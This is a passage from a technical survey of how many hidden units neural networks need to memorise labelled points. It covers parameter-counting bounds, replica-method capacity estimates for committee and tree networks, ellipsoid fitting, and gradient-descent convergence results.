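With real-valued labels, there is no factor of two between typical and worst cases. For N fixed points, the network maps each setting of its p parameters to a list of N outputs. *Size of Multilayer Networks for Exact Learning* also treats the network as a function of its weights. The network can fit every choice of labels only if these lists fill the N-dimensional space of labels.

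With ReLU units, the parameter space divides into finitely many regions, according to which units are on at which points. Within a region, the network's output at each point is a polynomial in the parameters. A polynomial map from p dimensions can't fill any volume in N dimensions if p is less than N, just as a smooth curve has no area. Combining finitely many sets with no volume still gives a set with no volume, so for almost every list of N real labels, a network with fewer than N parameters can't fit the labels exactly.

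For ReLU units, p is effectively m(d + 1), since one of each unit's d + 2 parameters is redundant. So m must be at least N/(d + 1), wherever the points are. In the MNIST example, 76 units have 59,660 effective parameters and fail for almost every choice of labels. The smallest number of ReLU units that can fit every choice of real labels on generic points is between 77 and 308, where 308 is the width of the slab construction.

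Threshold units do much worse, because a network with m of them can vary its outputs continuously only through its m output weights. The units have finitely many on-off patterns across the N points, and each pattern gives lists of outputs that fill at most m dimensions. If m is less than N, all the patterns together still miss almost every list of labels. This argument doesn't involve d, so extra input dimensions don't reduce the number of units needed. A constant added to the output gives one more adjustable number, which lowers the minimum to N − 1 units. Huang and Huang's construction reaches this minimum.

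Two threshold units with output weights a₁ and a₂ can output only 0, a₁, a₂ or a₁ + a₂. They can therefore fit three points with different nonzero labels only if one label is the sum of the other two. The labels 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition, but two units can't fit 1, 2 and 4 in any number of input dimensions.

Kowalczyk (1992) compared networks with fixed and adjustable hidden units. Both need the same minimum number of weights to approximate real-valued functions on a finite set of points. A network with adjustable threshold units can produce every dichotomy of points in general position using about 1/d as many hidden units as one with fixed units. Adjustable ReLU units also save hidden units on real-valued labels, but only because each unit has d + 1 useful parameters, and the total number of parameters must still reach N.

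### A unit shaped like a saw

Parameter counting requires some assumption about ψ, the function that each unit applies to its total. For example, suppose ψ(t) is the fractional part of t, so that ψ(2.75) = 0.75. This function rises from 0 to 1 between consecutive integers, then drops back to 0. A single unit that uses it can fit binary labels on any number of suitably placed points with one adjustable weight.

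For example, suppose the points 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line have the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. Written as the binary fraction 0.1011, the labels give a weight of 0.6875. Multiplying each point by this weight gives 0.6875, 1.375, 2.75 and 5.5, and the unit outputs the fractional parts, which are 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5. If outputs of at least 0.5 count as label 1, all four labels are right. Each doubling shifts the binary digits one place to the left, so the unit produces the labels in order. The same method works for any number of points, each double the last, with any labels.

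Random points work too, because for almost every direction u, the numbers u·x at the N points have no linear relation with rational coefficients. For any N labels between 0 and 1, Kronecker's theorem then implies that some multiplier λ brings the fractional parts of λu·x as close to the labels as desired. Montanari and Zhong point out that, with a saw-like ψ, a fixed number of units can memorise any number of generic points to any given accuracy.

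A network with the sawtooth activation ψ and fewer parameters than points still can't exactly fit most lists of real labels. The infinitely many teeth cut the parameter space into countably many regions, and the output lists from all these regions together have zero volume. They come arbitrarily close to every target without reaching most of them. Counting parameters therefore still gives a lower bound on the network size needed to fit real labels exactly, but with an activation like ψ it gives none for binary labels or for real labels with any nonzero error tolerance. A sine activation can also fit such labels with too few parameters, so Sontag's theorem can't hold for every analytic function.

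The digits of the weight still store the labels. If we rescale the inputs so that the largest of 60,000 points lies at 1, the weight has up to 60,000 binary digits (about 18,000 decimal digits), too many to store in the usual 32 bits.

Baum gave a simple bound for weights of limited precision. If each weight can take only g different values, a network with W weights has at most g^W settings and can produce at most that many labellings. To produce all 2^N labellings of N points, it needs at least N/log₂ g weights. With 32-bit weights, 60,000 points require at least 1,875 weights, or three hidden units in 784 dimensions, for any ψ. Urbanczik gives the corresponding limit for a single threshold unit as log₂ g labels per weight. Cover's limit of two labels per weight is tighter when g is above 4.

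### Limits on the weights and the margin

Montanari and Zhong obtain a stronger bound by restricting the size of the weights and requiring a margin. They consider N points from a Gaussian distribution with random labels of −1 or +1. Each unit's vector of input weights has length at most L, and so does the typical output weight, measured as a root mean square. The network has margin δ at a point if its output has the right sign and a size greater than δ. If such a network can achieve this margin on more than a fixed fraction above one half of the points, then

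N ≤ C md log(Ld/δ)

for some constant C. The result applies when N, d and m are all large, and the slope of ψ must not grow faster than a power of its input. A saw with sloping edges on both sides of each tooth meets this condition.

The proof makes Baum's argument about limited precision work for real-valued weights:

1. Lay a fine grid over the allowed weights. With grid steps proportional to 1/M, the number of networks on the grid is at most a constant times LM, raised to the power m(d + 1).
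2. Fix one of these networks and then draw the labels at random. The chance that it gets a fraction (1 + η)/2 of them right is at most e^(−η²N/2). For 60% of 60,000 labels, η is 0.2 and the chance is at most e^(−1,200).
3. Some grid network can succeed with reasonable probability only if there are enough of them to make up for this tiny chance. That requires m(d + 1) log(LM) to be at least of order N.
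4. Move each weight of the original network at random to one of its two neighbours on the grid, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged. If M is a large enough power of Ld, divided by δ, the output changes by less than δ at nearly all points, so the signs there stay right.

Then log M is of order log(Ld/δ), which gives the bound. Only about log(Ld/δ) bits of each weight noticeably affect the output.

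In the saw example with inputs between 0 and 1, L is about 2^N, so its logarithm is proportional to N and the bound allows the single unit. The bound also becomes arbitrarily weak as δ shrinks to zero. Montanari and Zhong stress that this reflects what such units can do, not a weakness of the proof. Exact fits to labels of −1 and +1 have a margin of 1 up to rounding, so the bound covers them with no further assumption about δ.

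If L and 1/δ grow no faster than some power of d, the network needs at least order N/(d log d) hidden units. Unlike the moment-curve bound, this one applies to random points and random labels, and it holds for many kinds of unit. Its constant is unspecified, so it gives no definite number for MNIST. But keeping the same limit on N with a tenth as many units would require log(Ld/δ) to be ten times as large, which means raising Ld/δ to the tenth power.

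## Where exactly is the threshold for random points and random labels?

The bounds so far leave a wide range for typical data. For 50,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random binary labels, the counting bound shows that a network needs at least 8 threshold units, while the slab construction uses about 50. Since the 1980s, physicists have tried to find the exact threshold with methods they developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses. They draw the points from a Gaussian distribution, choose each label by a coin flip and let N and d grow together. They look for the largest number of points per parameter, α = N/(md), at which some choice of weights almost certainly fits all the labels.

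### The volume of weights that fit

For a single threshold unit without a bias, only the direction of the weight vector w matters, so we can take w from the surface of a unit sphere. Each labelled point rules out half of this sphere, because w·x must have the right sign. Elizabeth Gardner measured the fraction V of the sphere where w gives all N points the right label. This fraction is now called the Gardner volume, and a fit exists as long as V is positive.

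The average of V over random data is 2^(−N) for every d, because each label halves it, so it has no threshold and does not show where this happens. With ten points in the plane, for example, the sphere is a circle and the unit can produce only 20 of the 1,024 labellings, so V is zero for 98% of them. For the other 20, V is an arc averaging a twentieth of the circle, which makes the overall mean 1/1,024.

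The average of ln V reflects typical data much better, because a few large values can't dominate it. It is hard to calculate directly, so Gardner used the replica method, which works with powers of V instead. In Urbanczik's account, it goes roughly like this:

1. As n shrinks to zero, (Vⁿ − 1)/n tends to ln V. It is therefore enough to know the average of Vⁿ for n close to zero.
2. When n is a whole number, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors, drawn independently from the sphere, all fit the data. These n copies are the replicas.
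3. Average over the data. For a Gaussian point x, the totals w·x of the n replicas are jointly Gaussian, and their correlations are the cosines between the weight vectors. The average therefore depends only on these cosines, called overlaps.
4. When d is large, one table of overlaps contributes far more than all the others. Find it by weighing how common each table is against how likely replicas with those overlaps are to fit the labels.
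5. Write the result as a formula in n, and let n go to zero.

The last step is the doubtful one, because the calculation is valid for positive whole numbers n, and many different formulas agree at those values but differ between them.

Step 4 also needs a guess about the table of overlaps. The simplest guess, called replica symmetry, is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. For a single unit, the average of ln V divided by d is then the smallest value, over q between 0 and 1, of

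½ [q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)] + α E[ln Φ(z √(q/(1 − q)))].

Here z is a standard normal variable, E is the average over z, and Φ(t) is the probability that another such variable is below t. The first part comes from how common the overlap q is, and the second comes from the labels.

The threshold depends on how the two parts behave as q approaches 1. The first part grows like 1/(2(1 − q)). In the second part, positive values of z contribute almost nothing. For negative values, ln Φ(−t) is close to −t²/2, so the second part falls like −α/(4(1 − q)). The sum therefore behaves like (2 − α)/(4(1 − q)). If α is below 2, the sum rises near q = 1 and its minimum is finite, so V is positive. If α is above 2, the sum falls without limit and V is zero.

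The method therefore gives two labels per weight, the same as Cover's exact count. It also shows how similar the solutions are, because q is the typical cosine between two weight vectors drawn at random from those that fit. With no labels, q is zero. As labels are added, the remaining solutions become more similar, and q reaches 1 at the threshold.

### When the solutions form clusters

Replica symmetry works for one unit because the solutions form a single convex region. If two weight vectors both give every point the right sign, so does any weighted average of them. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) note in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* that the replica-symmetric capacity is exact in this convex case.

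With a hidden layer, the set of solutions is no longer convex. If we swap the weights of two hidden units that have the same output weight, the network still computes the same function. But halfway between the original weights and the swapped ones, the two units are identical, and that network will usually get some labels wrong. The solutions can therefore split into separate clusters. Two solutions then have a larger overlap if they come from the same cluster than if they come from different ones.

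One-step replica symmetry breaking allows for this by dividing the replicas into groups, with one overlap for replicas in the same group and another for replicas in different groups. The physicist Giorgio Parisi, who devised the scheme for spin glasses, extended it to groups within groups. Full replica symmetry breaking has infinitely many levels of grouping, and the overlaps can cover a continuous range.

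Simpler estimates of capacity, such as the replica-symmetric one, are usually too high. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), the replica-symmetric value is generally only an upper bound when the solutions do not form a convex set. The same paper proves that replica symmetry still gives the exact threshold for one nonconvex problem, a two-layer linear network with a restricted number of hidden units.

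For ordinary networks, replica symmetry fails well below the threshold. In *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024) find that it fails at about 0.9 labels per weight for ReLU units. At the same ratio, solutions that differ only by a swap of hidden units split into separate clusters.

### Threshold units that vote

Physicists first applied the method to networks that combine the hidden units' outputs by a fixed rule, so only the first-layer weights are adjustable. Each of the m hidden units is a threshold unit that outputs −1 or +1. A committee machine outputs the majority vote of these values, and a parity machine outputs their product.

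Many of the calculations use a tree, in which each unit receives a separate block of the inputs, so the totals of different units are independent. A tree of m units, each with d inputs, has md weights, as does a fully connected network whose m units all receive the same d inputs.

For the tree committee, assuming replica symmetry gives a capacity per parameter that grows like √m, which contradicts Mitchison and Durbin's proof that it grows no faster than log m. One-step replica symmetry breaking reduces the growth to √(ln m), which is within their bound.

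Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, found the constant by dividing the Gardner volume into pieces. An internal representation lists the output of every hidden unit at every point. The weights that produce a given list form a convex region, so one can ask how many lists have a nonempty region and also give the right labels. For a wide tree committee, the logarithm of the typical number of such lists, divided by the number of weights, is about ln m − π²α²/256. It reaches zero at

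α = (16/π) √(ln m).

For the parity machine, the corresponding expression is ln m − α ln 2, which reaches zero at α = log m / log 2. The derivation is close to a simple counting argument. Each random label eliminates half of the internal representations the hidden layer can produce, because half have the wrong product. The network reaches capacity when about one remains. Monasson and Zecchina note that the number of representations for the parity machine exactly matches Mitchison and Durbin's upper limit.

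These formulas give only the leading growth for very large m. With three hidden units, the committee formula gives 5.3 labels per weight where a one-step calculation gives about 3, and the parity formula gives 1.6 where a one-step calculation gives about 5. The formulas also lack a full proof. In *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines* (1995), Monasson and Zecchina checked whether their solution is stable against the kinds of small change in the overlaps most likely to destabilize it. One kind makes it slightly unstable at finite width, but the instability vanishes as m grows, so they expect the result to become exact.

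For the fully connected committee, Urbanczik obtains the larger value (16/(π − 2)) √(ln m), about 14 √(ln m). This exceeds the counting limit from the previous section until m is around 10^35. If the calculation is right, the formula describes how capacity grows in the limit of large m, but it can't tell us how many threshold units a real network needs.

The fully connected committee can store more because anti-correlated weights make its units less redundant. If the weight vectors were perpendicular, a single threshold unit with their sum as its weight vector would agree with the committee's vote on about 80% of random inputs, however many units there were. The committee would then behave too much like one unit, which can fit only 2d labels. At capacity, the weight vectors are slightly anti-correlated and sum to zero, so no single unit can predict the vote of a large committee better than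 chance. In a tree, anti-correlated weights would make no difference because the units receive different inputs.

### ReLU and smooth units

For ReLU and smooth units, the capacity per parameter approaches a finite limit as the network gets wider. Nishiyama and Ohzeki study fully connected networks in which half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1, and in which training may change only the direction of each unit's weight vector. Their replica-symmetric capacity is

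α = 2 (⟨ψ′²⟩ − ⟨ψ′⟩²) / (Var ψ − ⟨ψ′⟩²),

where ψ′ is the slope of ψ, angle brackets denote the average over a standard normal input, and Var ψ is the variance of the unit's output. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1 with equal probability, so ⟨ψ′⟩ and ⟨ψ′²⟩ are both ½. The variance of its output is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The formula then gives 0.5/0.091, or about 5.50. For a tree, the ⟨ψ′⟩² terms drop out, which leaves 1/0.341, or about 2.93.

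The formula is easier to understand if we split ψ into Hermite polynomials, which have degree 1, 2, 3 and so on and are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. The replica-symmetric capacity of a tree is twice the average degree of these pieces, each weighted by its share of the variance. Linear units have degree 1, so a tree of them has capacity 2, the same as a single threshold unit. The quadratic unit ψ(t) = t² is a constant plus a piece of degree 2, which gives capacity 4. Threshold units have so much variance in high-degree pieces that the average degree is infinite, so the capacity of a tree of them has no finite limit as the width grows.

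In a fully connected network, the average leaves out the degree-1 (linear) pieces. The linear pieces of all the units add up to one linear function of x, whose weight vector is Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ up to a constant factor. This function has only d adjustable numbers, too few to help much in fitting many times d labels. It therefore pushes the output in the wrong direction at about as many points as in the right one, and the best solutions remove it by making Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ zero.

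Nishiyama and Ohzeki find that the vectors aⱼwⱼ have pairwise cosines of −1/(m − 1), the most negative value that all pairs can share. With 14 units, this is −1/13, an angle of about 94 degrees. They call this a division of labour, as in the committee machine. In ReLU networks they trained on random labels, the measured cosines approached this value as the number of labels per weight increased.

The table shows how the estimates change as the assumptions about clusters loosen. The error function, erf, is a smooth step similar to tanh.

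| Unit | Tree, replica symmetry | Tree, one step | Tree, full breaking | Fully connected, replica symmetry | Fully connected, one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 | – | – |
| Quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | – | 4 | 3.375 |

Quadratic units have no linear piece to remove, so full connections do not help them. Full connections help erf units most, because erf is close to linear. Removing its linear piece leaves 3 as the lowest degree, and the replica-symmetric capacity nearly triples.

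The values for full breaking are from Annesi and colleagues, who approximate it with 100 levels of clusters. Because the equations become hard to solve close to the threshold, they extrapolate to it from how fast the log-volume shrinks when the network must meet a slightly larger margin. This rate grows in proportion to 1/(α_c − α) near the threshold α_c, so its inverse falls to zero along a straight line. For ReLU units, the fitted line crosses zero at 2.6504, with an uncertainty of about 0.0005. The result assumes the replica method and this growth law, which they say nobody has yet proved, though their paper's title calls the result exact.

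### What has been proved for tree networks

*Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (Stojnic, 2024) supports these numbers using random duality theory, which replaces the original optimisation problem with simpler ones involving fewer random quantities. Repeated refinements of the method, called lifting, play a role similar to the levels of replica symmetry breaking. For wide ReLU trees, the first three levels of lifting give capacities of 2.9339, 2.6643 and 2.6534. The first two match the replica-symmetric and one-step values, and the third is just above Annesi and colleagues' 2.6504. For quadratic units, the third level gives 3.3669, just below the one-step value of 3.375.

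In *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024), Stojnic derives rigorous upper bounds for trees with any even number of units. With linear units, the capacity is exactly 2 at every width because the tree is a single linear function. For two quadratic units, the simpler bound is 5.498 labels per weight and the refined one is 4.065. For four units they fall to 4.660 and 3.657, and as the width grows further they approach constants that agree well with the replica predictions. The bounds are highest for two units, but a larger network may still fit more points in total because it has more weights if each unit keeps the same number of inputs, though each extra weight may contribute less.

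Upper bounds rule out fitting larger data sets but don't prove that smaller ones can be fitted. For fully connected ReLU networks, 3.812 is an unproven prediction from one step of symmetry breaking, and it's probably a little too high. In the tree network, the first step lowers the ReLU capacity by about 9%, and all later steps together lower it by another 0.5%. In the fully connected network, the first step lowers it by 31%, so later steps may also lower it more than they do in the tree.

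### 50,000 random labels in 1,000 dimensions

For N = 50,000 and d = 1,000, N/d is 50. With a capacity of 3.812 labels per weight, a ReLU network needs 14 hidden units (50/3.812 = 13.1, rounded up). The replica-symmetric value would give 10. With the one-step values, erf units need 12 and quadratic units need 15.

To fit exact real labels on the same points, even the best ReLU network would need about 50 units, and the slab construction uses 200. If only the sign of the output has to be right, 14 units can be enough. They have 14,000 weights for 50,000 labels, or about 3.6 labels per weight. The bound on limited precision from the previous section still applies, so each weight must be able to take at least 12 different values.

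Fourteen is an estimate, because the calculation first lets d go to infinity and then m. Here d is about 70 times as large as m, which is reasonably close to the first assumption, but 14 units are not many for a theory of infinitely wide networks. The network also has no biases, and its output weights are fixed. Letting the output weights vary would add only one parameter to each unit's 1,000 input weights. Gradient descent needs more than 14 units to find a fit.

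The estimate is for a margin of zero, so an output that barely has the right sign counts as correct. If every output must instead be at least one standard deviation of the network's output over random inputs away from zero, the replica-symmetric capacity for ReLU units falls from 5.50 to 1.43, and the network needs about 35 units. Nishiyama and Ohzeki's replica-symmetric and one-step curves are far apart only when the margin is small, so replica symmetry is less misleading here than at zero margin.

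### Quadratic units and ellipsoids

Quadratic units allow us to check part of this by hand. The network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x)² = xᵀSx, with S = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

S is a symmetric d-by-d matrix, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and d hidden units can produce any such S if the output weights may be positive or negative. Adding more units does not let the network compute any new functions. Since S has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and f is linear in them, the network can fit exact real labels on up to d(d + 1)/2 generic points. If the labels are random signs, the limit is twice that, about d(d + 1) points, by Cover's count.

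In 1,000 dimensions, these limits are 500,500 real labels and about a million random signs. A network with d units has a million input weights, so it fits about one random sign per weight, much less than the 3.375 in the table. Both figures can be right because the table assumes that m is small compared with d. Networks with m quadratic units produce matrices S of rank at most m, which have md − m(m − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. This is close to md when m is small, but only about d²/2 when m = d, because many different sets of weights then give the same S. At 3.375 labels per weight, the network would reach the limit of d(d + 1) labels at about 0.3d units, so wider networks can't maintain that rate.

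Now suppose all output weights must be positive and all labels are the same positive number. Then S is positive semidefinite, meaning xᵀSx is never negative, and the points where f equals the common label form an ellipsoid centred at the origin. If S has zero eigenvalues, the ellipsoid extends to infinity in some directions, like a cylinder. Fitting the labels means passing a centred ellipsoid through all N points.

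Random Gaussian points in high dimensions all lie close to a sphere of radius √d, but not exactly on it, so the ellipsoid must deviate from the sphere to pass through them. Saunderson, Parrilo and Willsky conjectured in the early 2010s, after numerical experiments, that this is possible for up to about d²/4 points, half as many as a matrix S can fit without the positivity condition.

Three groups independently proved the conjecture in August 2026: Misiakiewicz and Wen (*The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting*); de la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues (*Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting*); and Koehler and Sohn (*Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting*). In 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is about 250,000 points.

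In the plane, three generic points determine a unique curve xᵀSx = 1, but it may be a hyperbola instead of an ellipse, in which case S is not positive semidefinite. In higher dimensions there are usually many solutions S when N is below d(d + 1)/2, and the question is whether any of them is positive semidefinite.

Misiakiewicz and Wen explain the factor of two with a simpler problem, in which each data point contributes a linear equation with random Gaussian coefficients. The solutions form a randomly oriented subspace, and the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex cone. By a general theorem, the subspace almost certainly meets the cone away from the origin if there are fewer equations than the cone's statistical dimension, and almost certainly meets it only at the origin if there are more.

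To find the statistical dimension of a cone of symmetric matrices, we draw a random symmetric Gaussian matrix Z, take the matrix in the cone nearest to it, and average that matrix's squared length. If the cone were the whole space, the nearest matrix would be Z itself, and the average would be the ordinary dimension, d(d + 1)/2. For the cone of positive semidefinite matrices, the nearest matrix keeps the positive eigenvalues of Z and sets the negative ones to zero. Since Z and −Z are equally likely, the positive and negative eigenvalues contribute equally to the average squared length of Z. The cone's statistical dimension is therefore exactly half the ordinary dimension, or d(d + 1)/4.

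In the real problem, the coefficients are products of the coordinates of the same point, so they are not independent Gaussian numbers. The hard part for Misiakiewicz and Wen, and for Koehler and Sohn, was showing that this does not change the threshold. De la Cerda and colleagues instead build an explicit ellipsoid below the threshold and, above the threshold, an explicit certificate that no such ellipsoid exists.

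Maillard and Kunisky had already obtained d²/4 with the replica method, so the proof confirms a replica prediction. It doesn't test the harder predictions for ReLU networks, though, because the ellipsoids that fit a set of points form a convex set, without separate clusters. Maillard and Kunisky also predicted that the most obvious choice of S, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, stops being positive semidefinite at about d²/10 points. In 1,000 dimensions, a method that always picks this S would fail beyond about 100,000 points, although ellipsoids exist for up to 250,000.

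The constant ¼ depends on the Gaussian distribution. Koehler and Sohn prove that for points with independent coordinates of mean zero and variance one, under mild conditions, the threshold depends only on the coordinates' average fourth power, which is 3 for Gaussian coordinates. As this average falls towards 1, its lowest possible value, the threshold rises towards d²/2. At 1, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and all the points lie on one sphere, so an ellipsoid fits any number of them.

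## Can gradient descent find a fit at this size?

The slab constructions show that suitable weights exist and give a fast way to find them, by solving systems of linear equations. But practitioners train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of the total error on the training points.

These steps are not guaranteed to end in a fit. Nishiyama and Ohzeki note that training neural networks is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this in 1988 for networks with only two hidden threshold units. In such hard cases the network is too small to fit every labelling, and it is hard to find out whether a fit exists. With enough units for slabs, a fit to generic points always exists, but gradient descent may still fail to find it.

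Gradient descent might not find a fit at this size, because the loss is not convex. The loss usually rises and then falls along the straight path between two fits that differ by a swap of hidden units. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss but some labels are still wrong. It can't train the first layer of a network with threshold units, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The results below therefore concern ReLU units and other units with a useful slope.

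### A linear model inside the network

Most proofs avoid the local minima by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Suppose we move the input weights of unit j from wⱼ to wⱼ + vⱼ. To first order, the network's output at x changes by

Σⱼ aⱼ ψ′(wⱼ·x) (vⱼ·x),

where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. The neural tangent model uses this sum as its whole output. It keeps the starting weights wⱼ fixed and trains only the vⱼ. The model is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in its md adjustable numbers, so its squared loss is convex. Fitting N labels means solving N linear equations in md unknowns.

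A ReLU unit has slope 1 where it is on and 0 where it is off, so each unit adds its own linear function vⱼ·x on one side of a hyperplane. The slab construction uses the same kind of gate, but its hyperplanes pass close to chosen points, while the hyperplanes here are random.

At each data point xᵢ, the md unknowns have md coefficients, which form a list Φ(xᵢ). The N-by-N kernel matrix K contains the products of these lists:

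Kᵢₖ = Φ(xᵢ)·Φ(xₖ) = (xᵢ·xₖ) Σⱼ aⱼ² ψ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) ψ′(wⱼ·xₖ).

The equations have a solution for every choice of labels exactly when K is invertible, that is, has rank N. Since the lists have length md, the rank is at most md, so the tangent model can fit every choice of labels only if md is at least N.

The kernel also determines how fast gradient descent reduces the error. One step of size η on the squared loss changes the list of N errors, r, to r − ηKr. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so that part of the error never changes if λ is zero. If all the eigenvalues are well above zero, the whole error shrinks exponentially.

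A random features model also starts with a random first layer but trains only the output weights. Each unit then gives one number per point, ψ(wⱼ·x), so the lists have length m and the kernel's rank is at most m. Fitting arbitrary real labels therefore takes at least N units. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023) point out in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* that the same limit applies to the features in any hidden layer of a deeper network.

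For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, the random features model needs at least 60,000 units and the tangent model at least 77. Training the first layer gives each unit d adjustable weights instead of one, and even tiny changes to those weights are enough to make use of the extra parameters.

Having md at least N is not always sufficient, because the rank never exceeds d with linear units or d(d + 1)/2 with quadratic units.

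### When the kernel is invertible

Montanari and Zhong prove that the parameter count gives nearly the right threshold for other units. Their points are random on a sphere of radius √d, and the starting weights are random directions. If md exceeds N by a factor of some fixed power of log(md), the kernel is invertible with probability approaching one, so the tangent model can fit any real labels. N can grow like any power of d, as long as it is not close to d², d³ and so on. The result also requires that ψ not be a low-degree polynomial.

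The proof first averages the kernel over the starting weights, which gives the kernel of an infinitely wide network. For ReLU units we can work out this average by hand. Let ρ = xᵢ·xₖ/d be the cosine of the angle between two points. A random unit is on at both points with probability ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), so with a suitable scaling the average entry is

ρ/4 + ρ arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

On the diagonal, ρ is 1 and the two terms are ¼ each. Off the diagonal, ρ is typically about 1/√d, so the second term is of order 1/d. If N is far below d², the kernel therefore behaves roughly like a quarter of the matrix of cosines plus a quarter of the identity matrix. The matrix of cosines has rank at most d, but it has no negative eigenvalues, so the identity part keeps every eigenvalue of the kernel at about ¼ or more. This matches the limit of ¼ that Montanari and Zhong's theorem gives for ReLU units.

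They then show that the kernel of a finite network is close to this average. The relative difference is at most of order √(N/(md)), up to logarithmic factors, so it is small once md is well above N. For 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the averaged kernel is about 24. In a sufficiently wide network, gradient descent can then remove roughly 1% of even the slowest-shrinking part of the error at each step.

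The logarithmic factor is probably a weakness of the proof. In an experiment with ReLU units and d = 20, Montanari and Zhong varied the numbers of points and units and averaged over ten runs. As md/N crossed 1, the smallest eigenvalue sharply became positive and the training error vanished. But they computed the tangent model's solution directly rather than training a network.

### From the tangent model to a trained network

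A real network follows its tangent model only while its weights stay close to their starting values. Bombari and colleagues describe the usual proof method, which is to show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is large enough at the start, and then that the kernel has not changed much by the time the loss reaches zero.

Montanari and Zhong adapt an earlier theorem of this kind to a network of 2m smooth units with fixed output weights, and multiply the network's output by a constant α. The units come in pairs with identical starting input weights and opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. If md exceeds N by a logarithmic factor and α is at least of order N/√(md), gradient descent with very small steps reduces the training loss to zero exponentially fast.

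A larger α lets the network fit the labels with smaller weight changes, because changing the output by 1 requires the weights to move by about 1/α. The second-order terms that the tangent model leaves out are then about α × (1/α)² = 1/α, so a large α keeps the model accurate until the network fits the labels. When md is close to N, α must be of order √N, or about 245 for 60,000 points if we ignore the unknown constant. With α of order 1, as in a standard initialisation, the theorem requires md to be of order N², which means millions of units for these points. Montanari and Zhong think this requirement is probably an artefact of the proof.

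Earlier proofs required even wider networks. According to Montanari and Zhong, the first one, published by Simon Du and colleagues in 2018, needed order N⁶ units, which is about 5 × 10²⁸ for 60,000 points. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi later reduced the requirement to md of order N². These reductions reflect better proofs rather than a change in how many units training needs.

Bombari and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks with smooth units. Their result requires only that the number of weights between the last two hidden layers exceed N by a logarithmic factor, so layers of order √N units can be enough. Their theorem on gradient descent also uses paired units and a large output scale, multiplying the variance of the starting output weights by d³N², which is about 10¹⁸ for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions. In their experiment, they used a more ordinary start and trained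 four-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian points with Gaussian labels, using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The final loss fell from 1 to 0 once the layer widths reached order √N.

### Fitting random labels in one step

With a standard output scale, one large gradient step can fit random binary labels. Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, considers N Gaussian points with random labels of −1 or +1. The starting weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the number of hidden units, m, can be at most d. The output weights are −1 or +1 in nearly equal numbers. If N is at most dm/log⁴ d and m is at least log⁴ d, a single step gives every point the right sign with probability approaching one.

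The step adds to wⱼ a multiple of

aⱼ Σᵢ yᵢ ψ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of point i. Consider what this does to the output at one of the points when ψ is the absolute value, whose slope is −1 or +1:

- The point's own term pushes the output towards the right label by about ln d, because xᵢ·xᵢ is about d. The output before the step was only of order √(ln d).
- Each of the other terms is much smaller, because the product of two different points is only about √d, and the slopes of a unit at the two points agree about as often as they disagree. The labels give these terms random signs, so all N − 1 of them together contribute about ln d × √(N/(dm)).

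The point's own term therefore exceeds the interference if N is well below dm. This requires the average slope to be zero. A ReLU's slope averages ½, so the slopes at different points don't cancel across units, and the interference grows to order ln d × √(N/d). When N is much larger than d, the interference overwhelms the label. Daniely leaves ReLU units as an open problem.

The theorem applies only in very high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, log⁴ d is about 1,970, so m cannot be both at least log⁴ d and at most d. Daniely had proved a similar result in 2019 for random points on a sphere, but with an unusual initialization that made training essentially the same as fitting the tangent model.

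Bubeck and colleagues fit arbitrary real labels approximately by adding ReLU units in pairs. Each pair is a gate from the slab construction that opens where u·x is positive and outputs v·x there. They draw u at random and set v to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the points where the gate is open, which is the direction of a gradient step. On average, a suitable multiple of this pair removes at least a fraction of order d/N of the squared error, apart from logarithms. They then fit the next pair to the remaining errors. After order (N/d) log(1/ε) pairs, the squared error falls to a fraction ε of its original value.

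This requires well-spread points, meaning that no two lie in nearly the same direction and no direction accounts for too much of their variation. The constants are also large. For 60,000 random points in 784 dimensions and an error of 1%, the bound comes to nearly 70,000 units, more than the one unit per point that is enough for an exact fit. The bound shows how the number of units grows with N and d, but it is too loose for choosing a network's width at this data size.

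### Quadratic units have no bad local minima

For quadratic units, gradient descent can find a fit even if the weights move far from their starting values. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (Ge, Wang and Zhao, 2019) studies a network of 2d + 2 units with fixed output weights, half of them +1 and half −1. It proves that for up to d(d + 1)/2 generic points, every local minimum of the squared loss fits all the labels exactly.

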